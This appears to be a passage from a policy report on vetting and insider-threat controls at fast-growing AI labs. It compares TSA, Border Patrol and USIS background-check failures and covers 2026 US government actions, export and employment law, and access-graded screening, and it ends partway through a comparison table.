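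Most movement between labs is legitimate. California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so employers there have to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law, which protect particular information but let people take their general skills with them. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether confidentiality rules covered Google's internal library. Ding answered that they applied to the documents but not to a person's knowledge after they left the job. The law can in fact protect a secret that someone has memorised. An engineer might understandably think otherwise, because after several years on one system, few people could say exactly which parts of their knowledge are general skill and which are their employer's secrets.

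The new employer therefore also has reason to be careful. While it lasted, the order against Li would have stopped him from working on generative AI for OpenAI, whether or not OpenAI had done anything wrong. Legal trouble can also arise from the hiring process itself. In April 2026, a federal judge in California issued an injunction in a dispute between two companies that supply data services to AI developers, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). One company had allegedly obtained the other's confidential information while interviewing and later hiring one of that company's employees. A lab can tell applicants not to discuss unpublished work and stop new staff from connecting private storage accounts to its network. Its interviewers also need to know which questions not to ask, and during a hiring boom many of them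 will have recently come from competitors themselves.

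## Government agencies that hired in a hurry

Unlike the labs, some US government agencies have public figures on how many recruits they screened, how long the checks took and how many failed, because auditors reviewed their files after a burst of hiring. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) recruited tens of thousands of airport screeners in 2002, and the Border Patrol doubled in size between 2006 and 2008. The Justice Department sued US Investigations Services (USIS), a private company that ran background checks for the government, alleging that it had skipped part of the work. Auditors and prosecutors tend to look where something has already gone wrong, so these cases are better evidence of how vetting fails under pressure than of how often it does.

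### Airport screeners who started before their checks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave the newly created Transportation Security Administration (TSA) until 19 November 2002 to replace private passenger screeners with federal employees, and until the end of that year to do the same for baggage screeners. TSA met both deadlines. It hired about 55,600 people from an estimated 1.7 million applications, according to *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General. At the peak, TSA hired about 5,000 people a week.

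In July 2002, TSA's vetting office consisted of a supervisor, a new director and four adjudicators, who decided whether the results of a check made someone unsuitable. By August it had ten staff, but one manager thought it needed 50. TSA had contracted to hire 30,000 screeners and then almost doubled the number, so even a well-staffed office would have had to change its plans.

The plan itself was sensible. Each recruit had to pass two checks before training. A fingerprint search for a criminal record took two or three days, and a commercial check of credit, local criminal records and terrorist watchlists took seven to ten days. TSA would print a recruit's badge only after approving these results, and nobody could start work without one. Slower checks on education, past jobs and references could follow once the person was at work.

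The office that printed the badges could make only 200 a day, but TSA needed about 1,000. With the deadlines approaching, TSA told airports to issue badges themselves. This removed a safeguard, and people who had not passed a criminal record check received badges and went to work. Among 193 files with usable dates, the auditors found 131 screeners (68%) who had started before anyone evaluated their fingerprint results. TSA's records were too disordered for a random sample, so the share among all screeners could be higher or lower.

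Half of the fingerprint searches in the auditors' sample took a day or less, and the searches were not the main cause of delay. About 15% of all results suggested a criminal record, and many of these listed an arrest without saying how the case had ended, so an adjudicator had to find out. A lab that buys faster database searches could still face delays if it has too few people to review the results.

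TSA also lost track of whom it was checking. In February 2003, its staff collected more than 500 boxes of paperwork from a recruitment contractor whose contract had ended. The boxes contained the original forms of more than 20,000 screeners, which the contractor had never sent for the final background check. Of the final checks already under way or complete, 56% were for people who were not on the payroll at the end of May. The auditors estimated that unnecessary checks cost more than $7 million.

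By the end of May 2003, five months after the second deadline, the final check was still unfinished for 35,480 of TSA's 53,505 screeners, or two in three, and the fingerprint check for 1,015, or 1.9%. The 1.9% figure may be why TSA's acting head later said the weakness had involved "less than 2 percent of our employees", as quoted in The Vindicator's *Official cites lax security in hiring of screeners*. If so, the statement left out everyone who had started work unchecked and passed later.

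### Dismissals, mistakes and thefts

By June 2003, TSA had fired 1,208 screeners over their background checks, the great majority for felony convictions, according to Government Executive's *TSA chief says screener background checks complete by fall* (2003). That is about 2% of the people it had hired. Some kept working long after they failed. At one airport, the DHS Office of Inspector General found 13 disqualified screeners. For 12 of them, the airport deactivated their badges 89 to 255 days after TSA's decision.

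TSA's haste also led it to dismiss some screeners by mistake. Between about March and July 2003, 309 screeners contested their dismissals, and TSA reinstated 129 of them (42%), in some cases because it had confused them with someone else. The error rate among all dismissals was probably lower, since people who did have convictions had less reason to appeal. TSA's own rules entitled employees to answer unfavourable information before it acted, but it did not follow them. A lab that rushes its decisions could make similar mistakes.

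It is hard to tell whether the late checks led to crimes. From January 2003 to September 2004, TSA fired 37 baggage screeners for theft, and 36 of them had started work ahead of their background checks, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2005). But TSA had always planned to finish the slower checks after people started, so almost any group of screeners hired in 2002 would have a similar share. To link the thefts to late vetting, one would need to know how many of the 37 had a record that an earlier check would have revealed, since a first-time thief would have passed anyway.

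### Did the Border Patrol's new agents turn corrupt?

The Border Patrol offers a better test, because it has published several years of arrests. It grew from roughly 10,000 agents in August 2006 to just over 20,000 in December 2008, to meet hiring targets set by Congress. Its parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), received no additional resources for the offices that gave polygraph tests and judged background checks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, reported in *Border Security* (2012) that 144 current or former CBP employees had been arrested or indicted for corruption since fiscal year 2005. Of these, 125 had been convicted by October 2012. The rates below are based on GAO's figures for all of CBP.

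| Fiscal year | CBP employees | Arrested or indicted for corruption | Per 10,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 42,409 | 27 | 6.4 |
| 2006 | 43,545 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 2007 | 47,606 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 2008 | 52,543 | 21 | 4.0 |
| 2009 | 58,600 | 29 | 4.9 |
| 2010 | 58,724 | 18 | 3.1 |
| 2011 | 59,820 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 2012 | 60,591 | 12 | 2.0 |

The rate was highest in 2005, before the expansion. It almost tripled between 2007 and 2009, while the new agents were arriving, and then fell. The rise could mean that some of the newcomers were corrupt, but it could also reflect investigations of older crimes. One customs officer in El Paso, whom CBP suspected of taking the job to smuggle drugs, was arrested in 2007 for a conspiracy that began in 2003. Her arrest therefore counts toward the years of rapid hiring, although she joined before them.

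GAO did not break down the arrests by when people had joined, so its data do not link corruption to recent hires. The closest substitute is *Law enforcement corruption along the U.S. borders* (Jancsics, 2019), which analysed 156 corruption cases at CBP between 2004 and 2015. Of the 152 officers and agents whose length of service was known, 58 (38%) had served five years or less.

The 38% share of newcomers in Jancsics's cases is not evidence that recent hires were more corrupt than their colleagues, because many of the staff on the southwest border were also new. CBP hired 18,065 officers and agents for that border in fiscal years 2007 to 2011, and 24,057 were serving there at the end. If none of the recruits had left, 75% of the force would have had five years' service or less. If recruits accounted only for the growth of the force, and nobody transferred in from elsewhere, the share would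 have been about 34%. The 38% is near the bottom of that range. The comparison is rough, because Jancsics's cases cover more years and the whole country, and a corrupt agent may no longer be new by the time of the investigation.

Jancsics did find that the type of crime differed with length of service. Drug cases made up 56% of those involving people with up to five years' service, compared with 27% for longer-serving staff. He suggests that drug bribes tempted new officers because they often only had to let a vehicle through without inspecting it. CBP had 12 months to decide whether to keep a recruit, and training took up almost half of that time. He considers the 12-month period too short.

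Allegations against officers and agents followed much the same pattern as the arrests, staying between 12 and 14 for every 100 staff each year from 2006 to 2011. The southwest border had 57% of the staff and 68% of the allegations. A CBP official thought the inexperience of its many new agents might be part of the reason, but smugglers also have the most to gain from bribing someone there.

### Polygraphs and postponed re-checks

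CBP had begun giving polygraph tests to some applicants in 2008, but most of the people it hired during the expansion never took one. Supervisors at all four border locations that GAO visited were worried about these untested hires. The test results help explain why. Applicants failed 46% of the 11,149 tests given up to August 2012 and passed 40%, and the rest were inconclusive.

The polygraph failures do not show that nearly half of the untested agents were unfit, because CBP counted people who missed their appointment as failures, and a polygraph measures bodily reactions, which can come from nerves as well as lies. Applicants' admissions during the tests are stronger evidence. One said that his brother-in-law, a drug smuggler, had asked him to use the job to help bring in cocaine. Jancsics cites reports that about 30 applicants between 2006 and 2014 admitted that Mexican cartels had sent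 them.

Until June 2012, CBP gave the polygraph after the background investigation, so investigators had already looked into most of the people who failed. Either the polygraph caught things that investigators had missed in ten years of an applicant's history, or it failed many honest applicants. CBP could not tell which, because it did not record which tool had produced the information behind each rejection. A lab could easily avoid this mistake by recording whether a reference, a database search or an interview led it to reject an applicant.

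Hiring also took priority over checks on existing staff. CBP was supposed to reinvestigate officers and agents every five years, but officials told GAO that they did few reinvestigations from 2006 to 2010 because they were focused on hiring targets. By 2010, 15,197 reinvestigations were overdue. For the same reason, CBP did not regularly review the quality of its adjudicators' decisions. Reinvestigations are easy to postpone because the employee is already at work and no manager is waiting for the result.

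When CBP caught up on its overdue reinvestigations, it found little that it considered serious. By September 2012 it had completed 15,027, approved 13,968 and referred three people for possible discipline. About 62% of the approved files had initially raised some issue, such as dishonesty or drug use, that adjudicators decided needed no further action. The delay may therefore have done little harm, but reinvestigations may also be poor at finding corrupt employees, some of whom had clean disciplinary records when they were arrested. Without regular quality reviews, it is also hard to know whether the adjudicators were too lenient.

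### A contractor accused of skipping reviews

Labs that use outside firms for background checks run a different risk, that the firm will report work it hasn't done. USIS investigated current and prospective federal employees and contractors for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Its investigators interviewed people and collected records, and a reviewer had to read every report before USIS submitted the case for payment.

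The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014) accused USIS of releasing at least 665,000 cases between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40% of its total for that period, in which one or more reports had not had this review. USIS allegedly did this to meet its revenue targets, since OPM paid for each completed case, and not to keep up with any agency's hiring drive. But a contractor that has promised to screen a growing lab's recruits on time could also be tempted to skip reviews.

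According to the complaint, a manager in western Pennsylvania worked out each morning how many reports USIS needed to release. At the end of the day, he used a computer program to mark the reports nobody had reviewed as "Review Complete" and sent them to OPM. Staff called this "dumping" or "flushing". In April 2010, the manager wrote, "Flushed everything like a dead goldfish." Staff started with the simplest reports, which they considered least risky, and dumped more at the end of a month or quarter.

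USIS allegedly skipped the review meant to catch investigators' mistakes and then charged for it. A missing review does not mean that nobody investigated the person, or that the person was unfit for the job. Investigators may have done their work properly, and OPM staff separately reviewed some cases.

OPM became suspicious in April 2011 without rereading the files, when a week of data showed that a few employees had released far more reports than one person could plausibly have read, and that no reviewer had ever opened many of them. USIS blamed software problems, and the dumping allegedly continued for at least 17 more months, pausing while auditors were on site. USIS had a separate contract to carry out final reviews for OPM, and allegedly used what it learned there to avoid dumping the types of case that federal staff were likely to examine.

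USIS said it had appointed new leaders, strengthened oversight and cooperated with the investigation, according to the Center for Public Integrity. USIS and its parent were bankrupt when they settled in August 2015. They gave up claims to at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them, according to the Justice Department, and no court ruled on the allegations. Washington Technology's *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga* (2015) notes that USIS admitted no guilt.

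A lab could copy OPM's test by asking its screening firm for records of who opened each file and for how long. It could also repeat a few randomly chosen checks itself, so the firm cannot predict which ones. Paying a firm only for finished files, with a bonus for speed, would give it a reason to skip work, and the lab might not notice for years.

### How the agencies cleared their backlogs

In June 2003, a congressional committee told TSA to clear its backlog by 1 October. TSA reorganised its vetting office and brought in more adjudicators and contractors, including one contractor that had to judge 400 cases a day. TSA reported finishing the final checks on all but 451 of the screeners it had employed in May. A law also ordered CBP to start its overdue reinvestigations, and CBP completed 99% of them within about two years of that law. In both cases Congress set a deadline for the vetting,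 as it had earlier for the hiring.

The federal security clearance system cut its backlog from about 725,000 unfinished investigations in 2018 to roughly 200,000 by early 2020. The backlog had built up partly because OPM stopped using the contractor USIS in 2014 and lost many investigators. To reduce it, the government added investigators and grouped interviews at sites where many applicants worked. It also replaced some periodic reinvestigations with automatic record checks, so part of the reduction came from doing fewer full investigations rather than doing them faster.

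A lab that hires faster than it can screen could use the same methods on its growing queue of background checks. But clearing the queue does not undo what people did while they waited in it. TSA could fire a screener with a felony conviction nine months late and still end the risk that person posed at the checkpoint. Firing a researcher who fails a check in the ninth month would not recover model weights they copied in the second.

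### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

AI labs hire far fewer people. Even OpenAI's reported plan for 2026 required about 86 hires a week, compared with TSA's 5,000, so ten screeners would each handle fewer than nine files a week. Labs should also be able to afford the vetting. CBP's background investigations cost about $3,000 each in 2012, and at that price OpenAI could investigate all 3,500 of its planned additional employees for $10.5 million. A lab that falls behind has therefore probably hired its screeners too late or given them too little authority.

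However, a lab cannot buy the same investigation. Federal checks cover FBI files and government indexes of earlier security investigations. The DHS Office of Inspector General noted that private background checks did not search these records. American law also bars most private employers from giving applicants polygraph tests. TSA and CBP hired only US citizens for these jobs, whereas labs recruit people who may have records in several countries. Unless the government helps, a lab will usually know less about a new engineer than CBP knew about a new border agent.

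The agencies were also screening for different problems than a lab would. Most of the screeners TSA fired had felony convictions, which appear in a database. A lab worries more about people like Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets, who would probably have passed every TSA check except the one for citizenship. Nothing suggests that TSA's 2% rate applies to AI researchers, but if it did, Anthropic would have to dismiss about 115 of its 5,300 employees.

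High pay offers labs some protection against bribery. CBP officials thought that money troubles after hiring had made some employees willing to take bribes, and a well-paid engineer is less likely to have such troubles. But a lab's secrets are worth much more than a border agent's cooperation, so a buyer can offer more.

Labs' biggest advantage over these agencies is control over what new hires can access. A border agent patrols alone, sometimes out of radio contact with supervisors, and an airport screener has to handle passengers' bags from the first shift. Their employers could either wait for background checks or let unvetted people do the whole job. A lab can start an engineer on work that doesn't involve model weights and add access as the results arrive.

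Such a control can fail, as TSA's badges did. They were also meant to keep unvetted people out, but TSA gave up on them when a printing office could not keep pace. At a lab, a manager might similarly grant a new researcher full access because the screening team is three weeks behind and a training run starts on Monday. The lab has more freedom to refuse, because no act of Congress requires it to fill the job by a certain date. Anthropic said it deliberately slowed its hiring in 2024, which TSA could not have done without breaking the law.

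## What Washington asked of the labs in 2026 and what the law allows

A lab cannot search the government files that U.S. Customs and Border Protection investigators use, so it would need official help to learn as much about a recruit as they can. The Trump administration offered some help in principle in June 2026, five weeks after two senators asked the labs how they vet people. A week after the offer, the Commerce Department issued an order barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models.

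### Nine questions from two senators

On 29 April, Republican senators Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to the heads of nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and two younger labs, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), published by Banks's office, reproduces the standard letter and its nine questions.

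The senators asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access and how it detects insider threats. They asked how many people can access the model weights or closely related assets, and how that number has changed. They also asked how many Chinese nationals the company employs, how many of them have such access, and which roles, if any, it bars them from. The published letter set a deadline of 26 May, though Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gave it as 20 May. Neither the companies nor the senators appear to have published answers.

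The most useful answer would be how many people have access to the weights. It would show whether that number has grown as fast as total staff, which nobody outside the labs knows.

The question about closed roles is awkward for a company because naming jobs that Chinese nationals may not hold gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, while saying it has no such jobs invites the senators' criticism. This may be partly why companies have stayed silent, but they also normally want to keep security details from attackers.

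The senators also asked whether each company would tell the government if it suspected that someone linked to a foreign state had copied its weights. The answer isn't obvious, because OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 break-in to its staff forum.

The senators cited the conviction of the Google engineer Linwei Ding as evidence of the threat. A judge threw out his espionage counts four months later. The senators also cited a 2025 report that China's main intelligence agency targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that people with relatives or money in mainland China are especially vulnerable to pressure.

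### An offer of help with vetting

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, mostly concerns the military's and intelligence agencies' own use of AI. In one paragraph, Trump told the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships within 120 days with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. "Assisting with personnel vetting" is one of six kinds of help these partnerships may include, along with sharing threat intelligence and securing data centres.

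The agencies could therefore comply without vetting anyone, and no company had to take part. The memorandum also leaves open what help with vetting means. An agency could check a recruit's name against its own files, which would give a lab information it could not get elsewhere. Or it could comment on the lab's procedures, which a consultant could do just as well.

The 120 days ended on 3 October, and no agency has publicly announced that it is helping a lab vet its staff. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA had taken a key role in a voluntary programme that tests AI models. The programme does not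 examine employees. When Anthropic listed its new commitments to the government on 30 June, it promised early access to models, shared threat reports and joint research, but did not mention vetting.

Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the government's arrangements with AI companies are confidential. Some labs may therefore already be getting help that has not been made public.

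The government may soon require vetting as well as help with it. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a December Reuters report that NSA rules could require security clearances for people who use AI to work on cryptography, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. A clearance would require a full federal investigation. But the government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, so this rule would shut out permanent residents as well as people on visas.

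In the meantime, labs are hiring people who used to do this work for the government. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence roles in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. If Anthropic had no counterintelligence staff before 2024 and all of these hires stayed, it had one for every 104 employees at the end of 2024 and about one for every 95 this autumn. On that rough measure, counterintelligence hiring has kept up with the company's growth, though nobody has published what these people do or whether they review new recruits.

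### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before it released either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person. US export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

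The order had nothing to do with suspicions about those employees. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws.

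Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check its customers' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It was better placed to check its own staff, because American employers have to verify every recruit's right to work. There is no public count of the employees who lost access. Rumours spread that they included Andrej Karpathy, one of its best-known researchers, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* points out that he has a green card, which makes him a permanent resident and therefore exempt.

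The bar on foreign staff ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but kept the controls on Fable 5, according to a second letter from him quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer built-in restrictions. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls on both models, including those on releases to foreign persons inside the United States, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Foreign employees were therefore barred from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days.

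Lawyers doubted that Lutnick had the authority for such an order. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring a licence for particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. These doubts probably apply less to employees who handle the model's files, because giving someone a copy is much closer to what export law has always covered.

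The order also drew political criticism. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reports that five Democratic senators thought the administration had alternated between doing too little and overstepping. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warned that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models.

The thinking behind the episode may matter more to the labs' foreign staff than the episode itself. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by The Information that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether. Industry objections kept the ban out of an executive order in early June. Ten days later, Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The government could send the same letter to another lab.

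### How a deemed export works

Under Commerce Department rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the law treats the technology as having gone to that person's country. The department goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

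The law does not control published research or most of the daily work of a lab's employees. But a model can produce controlled information on request. For example, someone who tests whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon might receive an answer that the law restricts, even if no restricted document existed before.

Companies that make weapons, aircraft and chips have dealt with deemed exports for decades. They write technology control plans, which set out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security argues that labs should adopt these plans with one change, which is to record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs where other companies record who opened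 which file.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab hires a Chinese citizen with an American doctorate and a work visa. Her job is to test unreleased models.

The lab first asks about her immigration status. It should ask everyone entering similar jobs the same question, because asking only people with foreign-sounding names could be discriminatory. She has a visa but no green card, so she is a foreign person, and releasing controlled technology to her counts as an export to China.

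The lab then reviews what the job would expose her to. She can read published papers and use the company's public models freely. Tests of a model's coding or mathematics will usually be safe too. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical weapons are a problem because the answers may be controlled.

Next, the lab's lawyers work out which rules apply to those answers. If Commerce Department rules apply, she may need a licence. A British colleague might not, because some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. If the answers count as technical data under the separate rules for weapons, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

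She can start work on everything else immediately. Her account has no access to the weapons tests, and the lab logs her use of internal models. Her colleagues also need training, because anyone who pastes a controlled answer into a channel she can read has released it to her.

If a licence is possible and worth the trouble, the lab applies for one that covers only her and includes her résumé. Officials use the résumé to judge the risk that the technology will go elsewhere. She stays off the restricted tests until they decide. They may approve the application on condition that the lab keeps certain safeguards.

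Two years later she gets a green card. She is no longer a foreign person, so the deemed-export rule stops applying to her that day, even though her relatives in China, her savings and her opinions haven't changed. A lab that relied on export checks to find insiders would stop looking at her.

Almost none of this care would have helped under the order of 12 June. Without a licence, she and her British colleague would have lost access to both models, whatever they were working on.

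Fast hiring adds to the work of handling licences. OpenAI's reported plan required about 86 recruits a week. If, hypothetically, one in 20 needed a licence and each application took 12 weeks, the company would have about 52 applications pending at any time. Managers would have to keep each of those recruits away from part of their job while the application was pending.

### What an employer may find out, and must disclose

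Export law tells a lab whom to keep away from certain technology. Employment law limits how it can investigate them.

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers most background reports that employers buy from outside firms, not only credit reports. An employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and get their written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights, so that they can dispute mistakes. Federal agencies can delay this disclosure in national security investigations, but a private lab cannot, even if it fears that an applicant is a spy.

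California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, goes further with its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. The act applies when an employer uses an outside firm's report on matters such as an applicant's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation, and let the applicant request a copy of the report, which they can have even if they are hired. A spy who passed the check could therefore see what the investigators had found and work out what they had missed, which would be more useful to the spy.

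Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the California law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security quotes his testimony that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". The law doesn't ban these checks, but a company may decide against one if the applicant can read the result.

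An investigator might learn that an applicant's former supervisor now recruits scientists for a Chinese military institute. An honest applicant who reads the investigator's report can explain that the two haven't spoken in years. But if the applicant works for an intelligence service, the service can learn from the report which connection gave the applicant away, and send someone without that connection next time. The applicant might also destroy evidence before the FBI hears of the matter.

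Applicants have this right because background reports are often wrong. Many people share the same Chinese name once it is written in the Latin alphabet, so a search for foreign ties can easily attach a stranger's history to an applicant. The airport screeners whom TSA dismissed by mistake in 2003 could appeal, but a researcher can't contest an error if she never learns why a lab rejected her.

Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override California's disclosure rules for a few defined jobs. Either would meet Lyons's objection, but a lab that followed an agency's recommendation would be turning people away for reasons it couldn't check. Those people would need a way to challenge the result, perhaps before an official who can see the file.

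### Whom a lab may turn away

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing, but this protection covers only citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, not people on work visas.

A lab may generally refuse to hire people who need a visa. A rule against Chinese visa holders alone would be much riskier, because it could amount to discrimination by national origin. A lab also can't reserve jobs for citizens just because the work involves export-controlled technology, since export law lets permanent residents and refugees see that technology. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had led it to discriminate against non-citizens.

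Both laws make exceptions for some security requirements that the government imposes. If the NSA required clearances for cryptography work, a lab could turn away people who couldn't get one. The exceptions don't apply if the lab decides on its own that Chinese nationals are too risky, which is the kind of decision Grassley and Banks asked about.

### The case for restricting foreign staff

The strictest proposals so far concern government laboratories. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators urged the energy secretary to remove thousands of Chinese nationals from his department's facilities, according to The Washington Times (2026). About 3,200 had received permission to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that vetting cannot solve the problem because Chinese law requires all citizens to support the country's intelligence work and the government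 intimidates people overseas, according to New Kerala (2026), which drew on The Epoch Times.

The point about intimidation is serious. A researcher can be honest, dislike the Chinese government and still give in when officials visit her parents. No interview before hiring would reveal that, because it hasn't happened yet. The point about the law is weaker. The law applies equally to all Chinese citizens, so it doesn't help identify which of them would obey, and it is no help against spies from other countries.

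In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan, for allegedly planting a recording device at the company's headquarters. He is a Saudi national with a green card who had lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). He studied at MIT and worked at Meta before joining OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI said it found the device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

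Even if the claim is true, a rule aimed at Chinese nationals would not have covered him. Neither would the deemed-export rule or the order of 12 June, because a green card holder is not a foreign person. Screening might have turned up his part-time role at a venture capital fund that promotes technology in the Middle East. That role would have justified a conversation about conflicts of interest, but it is hardly evidence of spying. He joined while OpenAI was growing very fast, though nothing published so far shows that the company rushed or skipped his checks.

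### The case against treating nationality as guilt

American labs depend heavily on people from abroad. According to Just Security, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions.

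These figures don't show how many foreign persons work at any lab. Someone educated in China may be an American citizen by now, and many people who publish conference papers work at universities. Answers to the senators' question about Chinese employees would have provided better numbers. But unless the labs are very unusual, they would lose many of their researchers under a ban on Chinese nationals, and some would go to work for Chinese competitors. Dwoskin and colleagues report that Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, called in April for a faster route to citizenship for such workers, whom she described as a "national strategic asset". OpenAI would benefit from that policy.

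The Justice Department has already tried concentrating on one country, through the China Initiative, which it started in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft. By late 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases. Only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and in many of the others prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or affiliations. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. That share understates the strength of the cases, because some were still open and some defendants were in China, where US courts couldn't reach them.

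Some of the initiative's cases did involve real spies. In 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT a year after arresting him. The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who then ran the department's national security division, said he had found no sign of bias in its decisions. But he said that grouping cases under China's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department held people with Chinese ties to a different standard.

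That perception did harm. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities by the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Worried people were probably more likely to answer, and some who thought about leaving may never go. Still, a lab needs its Chinese employees to tell the security team when a stranger offers them money or an official contacts their family. They are less likely to report this if they expect the team to treat them as suspects.

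American arms export rules contain a more precise test for some employees of foreign companies, based on conduct such as regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, and business or financial ties there. Such a test, repeated after hiring, might have detected Ding's work for a start-up in China.

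## Matching the depth of vetting to the level of access

Checking a person's travel, foreign contacts and business ties takes far longer than searching a criminal records database, and a lab that hires 80 people a week would struggle to do it for everyone. Much of the effort would also be wasted on employees who cannot access the weights or any unreleased model. The main way to cope with rapid hiring is therefore to vet closely only the people who could do great harm, and to keep that group small while the rest of the company grows.

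The US government already grades jobs by the damage their holders could do, and investigates people accordingly. Just Security proposes three grades for labs. For most employees, a lab would check only their immigration status and search official lists of restricted people. It would also ask employees about their foreign contacts if they use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest scrutiny. For them, a lab could adapt the federal criteria for security clearances, including foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

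### Five sets of recommendations and rules

After interviewing 32 experts, RAND set out in a 2024 report how such grading could apply to model weights. It described five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The table compares the report's advice on staff with four other documents: *Foundational Security Practices*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers; the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI; California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026; and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft for the highest level by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026).

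| Source | Who is covered | Staff checks named | Binding? | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, from SL3 | All employees, with more for those near the weights | Background checks; extensive screening every six months for the second group | No | Outside security tests, but no compliance process |
| Frontier Model Forum | Staff of frontier labs | None before hiring; monitoring and training afterwards | No | Suggests independent audits |
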